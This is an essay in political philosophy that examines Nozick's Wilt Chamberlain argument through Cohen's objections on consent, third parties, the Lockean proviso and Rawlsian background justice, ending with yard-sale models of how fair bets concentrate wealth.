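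Nozick conceded that it would be disturbing if people's reasons for transferring their holdings were always irrational or arbitrary, but he took comfort that buyers under capitalism usually have an intelligible purpose. Cohen extended this concession, arguing that it should also disturb us if a buyer gets the expected benefit along with an unforeseen downside that outweighs it by the buyer's own standards.

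### Cohen's counterexamples

Premise 5, the preservation principle, depends on what makes a step just, which Nozick left unclear. Cohen's discussion suggests at least three ways to fill the gap:

- **No wrongdoing:** nobody acts unjustly in taking the step.
- **Voluntary transaction:** everyone who takes part does so fully voluntarily.
- **Full knowledge:** everyone takes part fully voluntarily, and would still have agreed if they had known what the results would be.

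The rolling pin that rolls into a neighbour's kitchen is a counterexample to the no-wrongdoing version. Nobody transacted, so the case doesn't count against the voluntary-transaction version, which Cohen took to be Nozick's own. To challenge that version, Cohen needed cases where people deal with each other freely and the result still looks unjust.

In one example, two people with the same talents and tastes each want to own a slave so much that they are willing to risk becoming one. They toss a coin, and the loser becomes the winner's slave. Most readers will think that this slavery is unjust even though both people agreed to the toss. But it is hard to use this kind of example against Nozick, since he believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

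Another of Cohen's cases is harder for Nozick to answer. Someone sells a stone for next to nothing when both parties believe it is glass, and it turns out to be a diamond. Nobody lied or used force, yet it is at least doubtful that justice is fully served if the buyer keeps it. A libertarian could answer, as Mack did about the rolling pin, that a transfer of title has to be informed as well as voluntary. But the libertarian would then have to say how informed, because a fan who doesn't know what the season's payments will add up to also lacks a fact about the transaction, and might care about it a good deal.

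Cohen himself proposed the full-knowledge version. It does not justify the results of the diamond sale or the coin toss, since the seller and the loser would have refused if they had known the outcome. Cohen found it plausible, but he said that it would justify few market distributions and that there might be stronger principles worth having. It would also still justify slavery when a person knowingly sells themselves into it, so anyone who thinks that slavery is always unjust would have to restrict the principle further.

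### A million fans

Even complete knowledge would not close the gap between agreeing to a payment and agreeing to the result. Suppose each of a million fans values the game at 60 cents and pays 25, a gain of 35 cents. Chamberlain's fortune then costs each fan 50 cents in lost influence, meaning that each would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. But one fan's quarter is only a millionth of the fortune, so it adds just 0.00005 cents to that fan's own loss. Ignoring that tiny amount, each fan's position compared with there being no season is, in cents:

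| | Nobody else buys | Everyone else buys |
|---|---|---|
| This fan buys | +35 | −15 |
| This fan stays home | 0 | −50 |

Each fan is 35 cents better off buying a ticket, whatever the others do. So every fan buys one, and each ends up 15 cents worse off than if nobody had.

The fans in this example know exactly what will happen, and they buy tickets anyway. D2 therefore satisfies Cohen's full-knowledge version if the test is whether each fan would still have bought their own ticket. We see the problem only if we ask whether the fans would have agreed to the whole season's payments taken together, which they would not have.

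In the example, Chamberlain gains more than the fans lose. He gains $250,000, or $200,000 if we count only what he earns above the pay of his next-best job, while the fans together lose $150,000. Someone who simply adds up costs and benefits should therefore approve of the season. But the fans have not consented to the result, which leaves every one of them worse off.

Cohen suggested that a convention might develop against making such payments, or that voters might authorise taxes that keep differences in wealth within limits they can accept. The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) reads this as the solution to a collective action problem, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. With the tax in place, people can trade freely without endangering an equality they value.

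We can work out the effect of a tax if we assume that the fans' loss of influence shrinks in proportion to Chamberlain's fortune and that the state divides the revenue equally among the fans. At the 20 per cent rate from the earlier example, Chamberlain keeps $200,000. Each fan gains 35 cents at the game, loses 40 cents in influence and gets 5 cents back, so they break even. Every further percentage point leaves each fan three-quarters of a cent better off, until at 80 per cent Chamberlain takes home only the $50,000 he could earn elsewhere and has no financial reason to play. Cohen thought that anyone who finds it obvious he would then refuse misunderstands either people or basketball. On these figures, any rate between 20 and 80 per cent leaves both Chamberlain and the fans better off than they would be with no season. This gives an egalitarian a reason for choosing a rate, which the case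 for a known tax did not.

But the figures are invented, and the conclusion that the fans end up worse off depends mostly on the assumed 50-cent loss. If everyone starts with $10,000, Chamberlain's $260,000 is about 0.0026 per cent of the society's wealth, and it is hard to believe that a million people each lose influence worth 50 cents as a result. If the true loss is below 35 cents, every fan gains from the season. Rodgers and Rodgers quote Mack asking what reason there is to think that the side effects of such fortunes are negative on balance. There may be very little reason to think so in the case of Chamberlain alone. The example works better as a model of much larger fortunes, or of a great many fortunes like his.

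The example does help with another of Mack's challenges. In *Self-ownership, Marxism, and Egalitarianism*, Mack (2002) argued that defenders of patterns must explain how "quite innocuous transactions" can introduce injustice into a just world, and that they can't. In the example, each ticket sold costs the million fans 50 cents as a group, so every sale does some harm, but the cost to each fan is too small to notice.

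Mack anticipated an answer like this. He argued that if defenders of a pattern object to something in the process that led to D2, they have given up the view that only the pattern matters. He is right, but egalitarians who accept D3 have already given up that view.

### Results that people could foresee

A libertarian may reply that people are responsible for results they could foresee, even if they didn't want them. Someone who drinks all evening and then drives home can't excuse a crash by saying they agreed only to the drinking. Likewise, the fans can see that many others are paying too, so they can foresee that a million payments of 25 cents will give Chamberlain $250,000.

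The drunk driver's own act causes the crash, though. The foreseeable effect of one fan buying a ticket is that Chamberlain will be 25 cents richer, and he will get the other $249,999.75 whatever that fan does. We could still hold the fans responsible as a group, but it is odd to blame a group for its decision when its members had no way of deciding together.

Being responsible for a result is also different from consenting to it. Commuters in a smoggy city drive knowing that cars cause smog, because one person staying home would not clear the air. They can hardly blame other drivers, but nobody would say they had agreed to the smog or lost the right to vote for limits on exhaust fumes. Similarly, a fan who bought a ticket probably can't demand the quarter back, but can still support a tax on next season's earnings.

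Nozick would ask why the fans should have any say over Chamberlain's wealth. He denied that people have a general right to a say in decisions that affect them, even deeply. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all their lives, but they have no right to vote on it. When the conductor Arturo Toscanini considered retiring, his orchestra's musicians stood to lose good jobs, but the decision was still his. Nozick thought that little remains for us to claim a say in once we set aside the decisions others have a right to make and the acts that violate our rights.

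These examples are convincing because each decision clearly belongs to one person. Nobody decides that Chamberlain will have $250,000. A libertarian can say that the fortune is the sum of a million decisions that each belonged to somebody, but so is the smog. The fans want a rule for what happens when they all spend a quarter, not a vote on how any one of them spends it, and the rule would apply to their own payments. Whether they may impose it on Chamberlain is a harder question. If they announce it before he signs his contract, he can accept or refuse the terms. If they think of it after the season, regretting their payments gives them no claim against him.

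### Agreements to hold back

If the fans care so much about influence, why don't they make a deal among themselves? Nozick discussed a similar puzzle about charity. Suppose every rich person favours a compulsory scheme that has each of them post a monthly money order to a particular poor person they never meet. If the state then dropped the compulsion, each contribution would still help the same recipient as before, so Nozick asked why anyone should stop.

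Nozick took seriously some of the reasons people might give only if others do. The causes of poverty might reinforce each other, so that one gift achieves less when others stop giving. People might also feel like "suckers" for giving when others don't, or might fall behind competitors who keep their money. Nozick replied that such people can sign a contract to give on the condition that the others do. The fans could similarly promise to stay away, or to pay only if Chamberlain accepts a limit on his earnings, as long as enough other fans promise the same.

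This reply has some force, because conditional promises work. Crowdfunding sites collect pledges from thousands of strangers and charge them only if the total reaches a target. If nobody in the egalitarian society even tried to organise the fans, we might reasonably doubt that they minded the fortune very much.

Charity is an easier case than Chamberlain, however, for a reason Nozick himself gave. His scheme keeps free riding to a minimum because each gift goes to a separate person and so has a separate effect. In a boycott, all the fans benefit from Chamberlain's smaller fortune, including any who break the boycott, and a fan who goes to the game while the rest stay home also gains the full 35 cents. The organisers would have to find a million people, sign them up and watch the gates to prevent a loss of 15 cents each. If this cost more than 15 cents a fan, the boycott would not be worth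 running. A bargain with Chamberlain for cheaper tickets would be worth more to the fans, but it would need the same million signatures.

Some people would never sign. Nozick thought that those willing to give should try to ignore people who refuse no matter what others do, because forcing them to give would violate their rights. That may be good advice when the refusers are few and harmless. It works less well if half the fans keep buying tickets, because on the same proportional assumption Chamberlain would still collect $125,000 and every fan, including those who stayed away, would still lose 25 cents' worth of influence.

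This is awkward for Nozick, who argued that maintaining a distributive pattern requires force partly because people lack the information and coordination to maintain it voluntarily. If people cannot tell how their purchases will affect the distribution, those purchases are poor evidence that they accept the result. And if they cannot coordinate, they cannot make the conditional agreements he recommended to people who want to give.

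Nozick contrasted the difficulty of keeping a pattern with the way markets pass on scattered information through prices. The price of a ticket reflects how much people like basketball, but not the resulting loss of influence, because a fan who buys a ticket bears almost none of that loss.

His remarks do count against egalitarians on another point. To set the tax, a government has to know whether the fortune costs each fan 50 cents or 5 cents, and it has no market price to consult either. Voters can report that they dislike great fortunes, but they give up nothing by saying so. The information problem therefore weakens the case for any particular tax rate as well as the claim that the fans chose D2.

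### Consent as a requirement

The other common reply is that Cohen asks for too much, because hardly any contract would be secure if both sides had to approve of everything that came of it. Suppose a householder buys fire insurance for thirty years and never has a fire. If they had known, they would have kept the money. If a transfer is just only when both sides would still have agreed to it knowing the results, the insurer seems to have no just claim to the premiums, and the winner of a bet seems to have no just claim to the winnings.

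This objection isn't a serious problem for Cohen because he treated full knowledge as sufficient for justice, not as a requirement. If all the parties would still have agreed had they known the results, the outcome is just, but an outcome that fails this test may be just for some other reason. The insurer is still entitled to the premium because insurance depends on neither side knowing whether there will be a fire, and both accept the risk. An egalitarian can also leave all contracts valid and tax what people make from them, just as states tax insurers' profits without cancelling anyone's policy.

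Reading the principle this way keeps the contracts valid but limits what Cohen has proved. He has shown only that the fans' consent does not guarantee that D2 is just. This is enough to block Nozick's argument, which needed that guarantee. To show that D2 is unjust, an egalitarian needs an independent reason to object to the fortune, such as its effects on other people.

Egalitarians also have to be careful about how they appeal to consent. Nozick pointed out that everyone might prefer some compulsory scheme to a voluntary one but disagree about which, so that no single tax has everyone's support. Cohen's tax is democratic, which in practice means that a majority votes for it. If 60 per cent of the fans vote for the tax, the other 40 per cent have not agreed to it, and Chamberlain may not have either. An egalitarian who objects to D2 because the fans never agreed to it as a whole can't defend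 D3 by saying that everyone agreed to it. They need some other argument for letting the majority decide, which the million-fan example doesn't provide.

### Chosen inequality and just inequality

In the argument so far, the fans have not chosen Chamberlain's fortune. In *Fairness and Legitimacy in Justice*, Cohen (2011) considered whether an unequal result that everyone knowingly chooses is just or only *legitimate*, by which he meant roughly that nobody has a just grievance against it.

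Cohen's reasoning began with gifts. To put figures on it, suppose ten people have $10,000 each, and all ten agree that eight of them will give half their money to the other two. The two then have $30,000 each, and the other eight have $5,000 each. Cohen thought this result was legitimate because it would be wrong to restore equality against everyone's wishes. But he also thought it was unfair, and he insisted that it was at least not fair by the criteria that had made the equal shares fair.

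Cohen then applied this to gambling. A and B have $100,000 each and are alike in every way that matters to justice, including a taste for betting. Each stakes half on a coin toss, and one ends up with $150,000 and the other with $50,000. Dworkin had distinguished *brute luck*, which befalls people, from *option luck*, which results from gambles they could have declined, and he held that equality does not require the state to reverse the results of option luck. Cohen agreed that the loser can't complain, but he thought this was because the loser had agreed to the bet, and that the agreement does nothing to make the result fair.

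On this view, premise 5 rests on mistaking legitimacy for justice. Free choice can preserve legitimacy from one distribution to the next without preserving justice. This distinction explains why many people are reluctant to undo an inequality that everyone chose, yet feel that something is wrong with it.

The later distinction between legitimacy and fairness also gives Nozick part of what he wanted. If D2 is legitimate, the state should leave it alone, however unfair it is. An egalitarian who wants to tax Chamberlain therefore also needs Cohen's earlier point that the fans agreed to their own payments and not to the fortune. Unlike the ten people in the gift example, the million fans never voted for the final holdings.

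Butt (2012), in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*, accepts for the sake of argument that Cohen is right about the coin toss, but denies that the same is true of every gamble. The toss is unusual because only luck distinguishes the winner from the loser. Butt suggests that an inequality can be fair if it results from a morally relevant difference between people, even if it is not proportional to that difference. Suppose two friends bet on a horse race and the winner has spent a week studying the horses. If good judgement is a morally relevant difference, the winnings could be fair, even though they are far out of proportion to a week's study.

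Chamberlain's income is more like the bet on the horse race than the coin toss, because it comes from being better at basketball than almost anyone else. Under Butt's looser principle, the $250,000 would be fair if talent is a morally relevant difference, which brings back the dispute about whether people have a claim to what their undeserved talents earn. The stricter principle, which Butt notes is patterned in Nozick's sense, would also require the size of the fortune to match the size of the difference.

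The philosopher Andrew Williams gave a more direct reply in 2013, arguing that gifts and gambles can preserve justice itself. There is a good case for this. The equal shares may have been just because they gave A and B equal chances to live as they liked, and not because the amounts were the same. The bet leaves that equality intact, since both had the same options and took the same risk. Cohen would have to say that justice would have been better served if they had kept their money, which is hard to believe when both wanted to bet and nobody else was affected. Cohen himself was not sure he was right, and ended his essay by saying that he would still be at the drawing board if the volume it was written for had not had a deadline.

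Even if Williams is right about A and B, his conclusion does not extend to the million fans. A and B both knew the worst that could happen before they tossed the coin, and either could have prevented it by declining the bet. A single fan who stayed at home would not have prevented Chamberlain's fortune.

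## How the payments affect people who did not take part

Premise 4 is about people who don't pay to watch Chamberlain play. They can't prevent him from becoming rich, but they still have to live in a society where he is. Nozick wrote that "their shares are not changed" when others pay Chamberlain, and concluded that they have no complaint of justice. Cohen replied that a person can keep the same holding and still be able to do less with it.

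### Effective shares

Cohen used the term *effective share* for what a person can do with their holdings. It depends on how much they have, but also on how much other people have and how evenly those other holdings are spread.

Suppose four people have $100 each. Two of them each pay $30 to hear a third sing, and the fourth stays away. The singer now has $160, the two listeners have $70 each, and the abstainer still has $100. The next day the only good plot of land in the area comes up for auction, and all four want it enough to spend everything they have. If the auction had been held before the concert, they would all have bid $100 and drawn lots, giving the abstainer one chance in four. Now the singer bids $101 and wins, so the abstainer has no chance of getting the plot despite having lost no money.

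This result depends on there being only one plot. If there were two plots and nobody needed more than one, the abstainer would have an even chance of getting one for $100 before the concert. After the concert, the abstainer would be certain to get one for just over $70, because the listeners couldn't bid any higher. Likewise, an extra citizen who stays home in Nozick's story can outbid everyone except Chamberlain, because they end the season with $10,000 while the million spectators have $9,999.75 each.

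Cohen's claim allows for this. He said that a person will "often be better placed" when others have equal shares, and that third parties may have an interest against the contract. This is most likely when rich people compete for things in fixed supply, such as riverside land or places at the best school. It is less likely if the singer spends her $60 on bread, because the baker can bake more.

### Options that other people take away

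Nozick considered in a footnote whether a transfer might change a third party's options, although Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) says that he does not address how a trade can make outsiders worse off. He replied by asking what we would say if the two parties had independently used their holdings in the same way. He may have been thinking of cases like this one: two strangers each buy one of the last two seats on a ferry, and a third traveller misses the boat. Neither stranger has transferred anything to the other, and nobody has wronged the traveller. On this reading, Nozick is asking why the same loss should be an injustice when it results from an exchange.

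If the other three had bid independently with their original $100 each, they could have matched the abstainer's bid but not beaten it. But the singer could have made the extra $60 by growing vegetables in her own garden, and the abstainer would then have lost the plot without any transfer between the other three. A consistent egalitarian should treat the two cases alike and object to the gap in bidding power however it arose. That objection applies to much more than payments to performers.

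Nozick added that the objection does not apply to things people value purely for their own sake. If people could transfer pleasant experiences to each other, an hour of pleasure would be just as pleasant however much the neighbours had. That is true, but his spectators hold money, which is valuable almost entirely for what it can buy.

In the same footnote, Nozick found it "incomprehensible" that making an outsider more envious could give rise to a claim of justice. By his definition, an envious person who can't have something would rather that nobody else had it either. The abstainer can object to the payments without feeling this way. If the listeners had paid the singer in restaurant vouchers, an envious abstainer would mind just as much, but one who only wanted the plot would not, because nobody could bid for it with vouchers. Nozick's dismissal of envy therefore does not answer Cohen.

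Nozick accepted that relative position matters to people. He described a man in an isolated village who sinks 15 out of 150 jump shots while his neighbours sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until the professional player Jerry West turns up. Nozick suggested that some inequalities hurt people's self-esteem because they believe the other person deserves the higher position. The villager's disappointment is real, but nobody had a duty to spare him the comparison with West.

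Nozick's marriage example also shows that people can narrow someone's options without wronging them. Twenty-six women and twenty-six men all want to marry, and each sex agrees on how to rank the other, from A to Z and from A′ to Z′. A and A′ choose each other. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but they settle for each other. This continues down the list until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick used the example to show that Z and Z′ still marry voluntarily, but it bears on wronging too, since B has no grievance against A for marrying A′.

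Nozick applied the same reasoning to a worker who must take a job or starve. On his view, the worker takes the job voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. That condition is easy to meet in the marriage case, because nobody has a claim to marry a particular person, but harder to meet in the worker's case, because egalitarians deny that the others had an unlimited right to everything the worker might have lived on. Even so, the marriage example succeeds against anyone who thinks that losing an option is enough to ground a complaint, because B had an interest against A's wedding, like the interest Cohen identified against the contract, but no claim to prevent it.

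Nozick came closer to Cohen when he discussed equality of opportunity. He noticed that sellers and employers often don't care whom they deal with, as long as the person meets their terms. Giving people equal chances of being chosen would then violate no right of the seller or of the better-placed buyer, who is entitled to what they have but not to have more than someone else. He allowed that we could see the better-placed person as "blocking or impeding" the other. He contrasted this with people on unconnected planets, where it would be better, but not fairer, if the poorer planet had more resources. The auction fits his description of impeding well, because the seller will take anyone's money and the singer's extra $60 stops the abstainer from having a chance.

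Nozick still rejected any right to equal opportunity because, without "magic wands", the resources for it have to come from someone. He held that people's rights over particular things "fill the space of rights", leaving no room for a general right to be in some material condition. His answer to the abstainer therefore depends on the singer having full title to the $60, so premise 4 cannot settle the matter without premise 2.

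### The water hole

Nozick did accept that some outsiders have a claim. Locke had said that people who take unowned things must leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick considered an argument that this rule would forbid all permanent private property. Suppose Y takes the last free land. That makes Z, who is left with none, worse off, so Y had no right to take it. But then X, who took land just before Y, left Y with none that Y could rightfully take, so X had no right either. The same reasoning applies to everyone who took land earlier, back to the first owner.

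To block this argument, Nozick distinguished between Z losing the chance to own land and Z losing the use of land that used to be open to everyone. His version of the Lockean proviso counts only the second loss, and owners can compensate for it.

The proviso also limits what people may buy. Nozick held that if nobody may appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may purchase it all either, though he allowed that the rule might only forbid charging certain prices for it. He imagined a buyer who sends secret bids to every owner of some substance. Each owner sells, believing they can easily get more from the others. Together the sales can breach the proviso, even though each one is voluntary.

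Owners can lose some of their rights through no fault of their own. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. (Nozick said the case would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to keep it from drying up.) Similarly, someone who owns the only island in the area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it.

The water hole example helps egalitarians answer Nozick's question about how an exchange between two people could give a third person a new claim. The drought gives a thirsty traveller a claim on this particular owner that the traveller did not have before, although nobody has stolen anything. The traveller always had a claim not to fall below a certain level, and after the drought only this owner can meet it. An egalitarian can say that the abstainer similarly always had a claim to fair access, which the equal shares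 in D1 satisfied and the new shares do not. Nozick can deny that the abstainer ever had such a claim, but he can't object that claims never arise in this way.

Rodgers and Rodgers use the proviso to answer Barnes, who worried that many payments like those to Chamberlain could together seriously harm others. They are right that Nozick did not ignore such effects. But how much his theory protects outsiders depends on the level below which they must not fall.

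### A low baseline

Nozick thought the proviso would "(almost?) never" take effect. One reason is that buying up a scarce thing raises the price of what remains, which makes it harder to buy it all. A more important reason is that the proviso's baseline is how people would have fared if things had stayed open to common use. Nozick thought private property makes societies far more productive, because it puts resources in the hands of those who can use them best and encourages people to experiment. He therefore expected people to fall below the baseline only in a catastrophe or on a desert island.

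Suppose people could live on the equivalent of $5 a day by gathering food from unowned land. A landless labourer who earns $20 a day has no complaint under the proviso, whether the landowner makes $40 or $40,000. The abstainer has no complaint either, because the proviso doesn't count their lost chance to own the plot, and they are presumably still better off than they would be living on unowned land.

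The proviso doesn't guarantee that people get what they need, either. Nozick said that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on their own terms. Patients who can't meet those terms are no worse off than if the researcher had never made the drug.

Cohen (1995), in *Self-ownership, world-ownership, and equality*, criticised Nozick's choice of comparison. If someone claims a beach, provides lifeguards and charges for admission, the owner satisfies the proviso as long as visitors are no worse off than before. But someone else might have provided a better service for 50 cents, and Nozick's test leaves out this alternative.

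Crooked Timber also objects to the baseline. It points out that Thomas Hobbes, like Nozick, started from the state of nature, but concluded that people must submit to absolute state power. This counts against Nozick's baseline, because a dictator could also leave everyone better off than they would be in the state of nature. Crooked Timber suggests comparing people's position with the status quo instead. But the status quo is a poor baseline for egalitarians, because it would give today's rich a complaint against almost any redistribution.

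Nozick admitted he had not settled where the baseline should be. He thought it would help to know how much income comes from natural resources rather than human effort, and cited the economist David Friedman's suggestion that natural resources accounted for at most 5 per cent of American national income. If so, compensating people for the loss of unowned land and raw materials might cost fairly little. But Friedman had not estimated how much existing wealth was based on such income in the past. The figure also leaves open whether outsiders have a claim to part of what people have produced with those resources.

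Some libertarians would rather drop the proviso. *Self Ownership World Ownership Initial Acquisition*, published in *Libertarian Papers*, grants Cohen's argument that nobody could satisfy Nozick's version and defends the philosopher Jan Narveson's view that acquisition needs no proviso at all. Dropping the proviso avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, but it removes Nozick's reason for limiting what the owner of the last water hole may charge.

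### People not yet born

According to premise 4, third parties still have their own shares, but people born after the season had no shares in D1 to keep. Cohen included them among the people whose interests the contract may harm. Unlike the abstainer, they had no chance to buy a ticket, organise a boycott or vote for a tax.

Suppose each of the four people in the auction example has one child and leaves that child everything. Ignoring the auction, each child would inherit $100 if there were no concert. With the concert, the singer's child inherits $160, the abstainer's child $100, and the listeners' children $70 each. The listeners' children each inherit $30 less because of a concert they did not hear.

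The payments leave the listeners' children with a smaller inheritance and stronger competition. A libertarian can fairly answer the complaint about inheritance, because the listeners could have spent the $30 on sweets and their children would have had no right to stop them. This does not answer the complaint about competition, because if both listeners had bought sweets from a distant town, their children would not have had to bid against a child with $160.

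Nozick thought private property benefits future people because it gives owners a reason to save resources for future markets. He also allowed that property rights that were unobjectionable at first might have to shrink over time. In one of his examples, someone finds a substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease, and takes the whole supply. At first this makes nobody worse off, because nobody else would have found it. But as the years pass, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have, and Nozick suggested that a limit on bequeathing the substance might then be justified. He gave a similar reason for letting patents expire.

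Distant generations raise a further difficulty. A season of basketball affects who meets whom and when they have children, so most people alive two centuries later might never have existed without it. These people can hardly complain that the payments left them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

An egalitarian can avoid this difficulty by basing the claim on what people are owed when they arrive, rather than on harm from past payments. A child who moves to a town can claim a place at its school without showing that the town's founders harmed anyone. Any later arrival could make the same kind of claim, including a digital mind if it has interests that matter. Nozick would ask why arriving somewhere should give anyone a claim on what other people already own. The egalitarian then needs a principle about what a society owes its members, because the fact that newcomers have an interest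 does not by itself show that they are owed anything.

### When a loss becomes a claim

To turn Cohen's point into a claim of justice, an egalitarian has to say what the outsider was owed and why the new distribution fails to provide it. This is hardest for the abstainer's lost bid, because somebody has to lose an auction and all four wanted the plot equally. An egalitarian could say that equal shares were meant to give everyone equal bidding power, but then a moderate tax would be nearly useless. If the state taxes 20 per cent of the singer's $60 and divides the money equally among the other three, she has $148 and the abstainer has $104, so she still wins the auction. The abstainer can't match her until the tax reaches $45, or three-quarters of what she earned.

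If equal chances at the plot matter, the state could sell it for $70 to a buyer chosen by lot. This would restore the abstainer's one-in-four chance and let the singer keep her $60 for other things. Many countries do something similar with votes and transplant organs, which even the rich may not buy. Most lost bids don't matter enough to justify even a lottery and are just setbacks, like B's disappointment about A′.

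The abstainer has a much stronger complaint if the plot contains the only well. Nozick would agree if losing access to the water leaves the abstainer below the baseline. An egalitarian can go further and say that serious need gives people a claim even where the proviso does not, as with the researcher's drug. Nozick rejected this, holding that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, because other people may have rights over those things. His view is hard to accept when the researcher could easily spare the drug and patients will die without it. But a person can reject it without believing in equality, by holding only that nobody should go without necessities. Once everyone has them, that rule doesn't limit how rich the singer may become.

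Children's starting points provide a better argument for limiting inequality itself, because no child chose their parents or turned down a chance to earn more. Not every advantage is unfair to other children, though. Nozick asked whether it is unfair for one child to grow up with a swimming pool when another has none, and he was right that the pool doesn't hold the second child back. But if a school has only a hundred places, each place that a richer child gains through private tutoring is one that another child doesn't get.

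An egalitarian who rejects the unlimited form of premise 2 can support an inheritance tax to narrow such gaps. Egalitarians would then have to decide how equal starting points should be, since children also gain from their parents' conversation and encouragement, which few people would want the state to equalise.

Being subject to another person's will is a different kind of loss. Suppose the singer builds a house on her plot and is the only landlord within reach. The abstainer rents a comfortable room from her at a fair price and has everything they need. But she can evict them for a remark she dislikes, so they watch what they say. A second landlord would largely solve this problem even if both landlords were very rich, so the size of the wealth gap is not the real problem.

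*Inequality, Freedom, and Power* uses Nozick's water hole example to argue that the state may prevent accumulations of wealth that risk making many people subservient to a few. The conclusion may be right, but the example gives it little support, because the people in the desert need the water to live, whereas this tenant is comfortable and well above Nozick's baseline.

Mack's "self-ownership proviso", which Rodgers and Rodgers describe, comes closer. It forbids people to use their property in ways that severely limit others' ability to use their own talents and energies, even without physical contact. Mack cites Hong Kong as a place where people had no unowned land to claim but had increasingly good opportunities to use their abilities. The proviso would probably forbid a landlord to shut a tenant out of all work, but not to make the tenant careful about what they said.

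An egalitarian who objects to the second landlord has to add that people have a claim not to live at someone else's mercy, and that this claim limits what owners may do with their property. Chamberlain's $250,000 is still a poor example of the problem, because in a society where a million other people have nearly $10,000 each, a tenant who dislikes him can probably rent from someone else.

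## How fair exchanges add up to unequal power

One season of basketball makes one man fairly rich and leaves nobody else noticeably poorer. But Nozick's preservation principle applies to any number of transfers, so it must also hold after fifty seasons and all the other sales, loans and bequests people make in those years. In "The Basic Structure as Subject" (1977), Rawls argued that the principle fails over such a long period, because agreements that are fair when made can gradually destroy the conditions that made them fair.

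### Background justice

Rawls used *basic structure* to mean a society's main institutions taken together, including its constitution, property law, economy and families. He thought these institutions have to maintain *background justice*, the social conditions under which private agreements are fair. For instance, people need a real chance to learn skills and earn a living, and the wealth they bargain with must have come to them properly. Those conditions may hold in one generation. But people then trade, save, move house and leave money to their children, and after some decades a few of them bargain from a far stronger position than the rest, even if nobody has cheated or noticed the change.

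If so, we can't tell whether an agreement is fair by looking only at the people who made it. Suppose two warehouse workers in different towns sign identical contracts at $15 an hour, and nobody threatens or deceives either of them. One town has thirty employers and good free schools. In the other, a single family owns every workplace, and hardly anyone can afford to train for different work. On Rawls's view, the contract in the first town may well be fair and the one in the second unfair.

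Rawls thought it hopeless to ask individuals to prevent this drift themselves. A baker, for example, couldn't obey a rule against selling loaves in ways that, combined with everybody else's sales, will narrow some stranger's prospects in forty years. Rawls therefore proposed a division of labour in which individuals follow simple rules against such things as fraud and duress and otherwise pursue their own aims, while institutions such as income and inheritance taxes keep correcting the overall result. An egalitarian who accepts this doesn't have to find fault with Chamberlain or his fans.

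Nozick anticipated the appeal to background institutions. In his footnote on third parties' options, he wrote that such institutions need their own justification unless they arise from people's voluntary actions, and that his argument assumed nothing beyond a minimal state. Rawls's justification is that agreements settle who owns what only if people make them in fair conditions, so anyone who relies on agreements has a reason to maintain those conditions. A libertarian can reject this by applying Nozick's test, under which an agreement is valid if nobody violated anyone's rights. The contract in the one-family town passes that test as easily as the other, so by that standard nothing has eroded.

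Ordinary law does not fully support Nozick on this point. Maritime courts can set aside a salvage contract if a tug's captain demanded an outrageous price from a ship in danger, even though the tug did not cause the danger. But that rule is for emergencies, and Rawls's argument requires a similar rule for everyday bargaining. It also depends on the factual claim that fair exchanges tend to produce very unequal bargaining positions.

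### Fair bets that make one player rich

The physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced a model in 2002 that shows how fair dealings could have this effect. In the yard-sale model, two people bet on a fair coin again and again, each time staking a fixed fraction of what the poorer one has, so that nobody can lose everything on one toss. Suppose the fraction is 20 per cent, the poorer player has $80 and the richer has $120. After two tosses the player who started with $80 has one of these amounts:

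| Results for the poorer player | After one toss | After two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | $96 | $115.20 |
| Win, lose | $96 | $76.80 |
| Lose, win | $64 | $76.80 |
| Lose, lose | $64 | $51.20 |

The four results are equally likely and average exactly $80, so the bets are fair in the gambler's sense, but three of the four leave the poorer player with less than $80. The player stakes more after a win and less after a loss, so a loss after winning $16 is $19.20, while a win after losing $16 is only $12.80. In either order, a win and a loss together cost the poorer player 4 per cent of the original $80, which the richer player gains.

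In a large group of people who bet in random pairs, one person eventually owns everything. Börgers and Greengard (2024), in *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases*, give an elementary proof, and a simplified version needs only school algebra. It uses the sum of the squares of everyone's wealth. For the two players above, the sum is 80² + 120² = 20,800. If the poorer player wins the first toss, it becomes 20,032, and if they lose, it becomes 22,592. The average is 21,312, a rise of 512, which is twice the square of the $16 stake. Every fair bet raises the expected sum in this way. But the sum can never exceed the square of the total wealth, here 40,000, so the stakes must approach zero. Since each stake is a fixed fraction of the poorer player's wealth, the wealth of the poorer player in every pair must approach zero too.

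Skill doesn't affect who ends up owning everything. If everyone starts with the same amount, everyone has the same chance. Börgers and Greengard note that caution doesn't change those chances either, as long as nobody stops taking risks altogether. They also consider a society in which only some pairs of people trade with each other. Several people can then end up rich, but everyone who trades with a rich person ends up with nothing. This outcome resembles a country of company towns, so it is closer to Rawls's worry than one person owning everything would be.

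Giving the poorer player better terms may not prevent this. In Scientific American's *Is Inequality Inevitable?*, the mathematician Bruce Boghosian describes a version in which the poorer player gains 20 per cent on a win and loses only 17 per cent on a loss. Each toss favours the poorer player on average, but five wins and five losses turn $100 into $98.02. In simulations with 1,000 people, one person still ends up with almost everything.

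A small tax prevents it, at least in the basic model. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rises to 1 without redistribution, but that the spread of wealth stabilises with it. To see why, suppose that after each toss the state takes 1 per cent of whatever anyone holds above the average and gives it to people below the average. If the poorer player has fallen to $10 and the richer has $190, the tax brings the poorer player 90 cents a toss. A win and a loss together cost them only 40 cents, because they stake only about $2 at a time. The poorer they get, the less they stake and the more they receive, and the two effects balance when they have roughly $33. Even at a tenth of that tax rate, the balance comes at about $5 rather than zero.

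Boghosian also biased the coin towards the richer player, to represent advantages such as cheaper loans and better financial advice. A tiny group then ends up with a fixed share of all wealth unless the redistributive tax is large enough to offset the bias. The values that best matched American households in 2016 were 0.050 for the bias and 0.036 for redistribution, which give the group 28 per cent under his formula.

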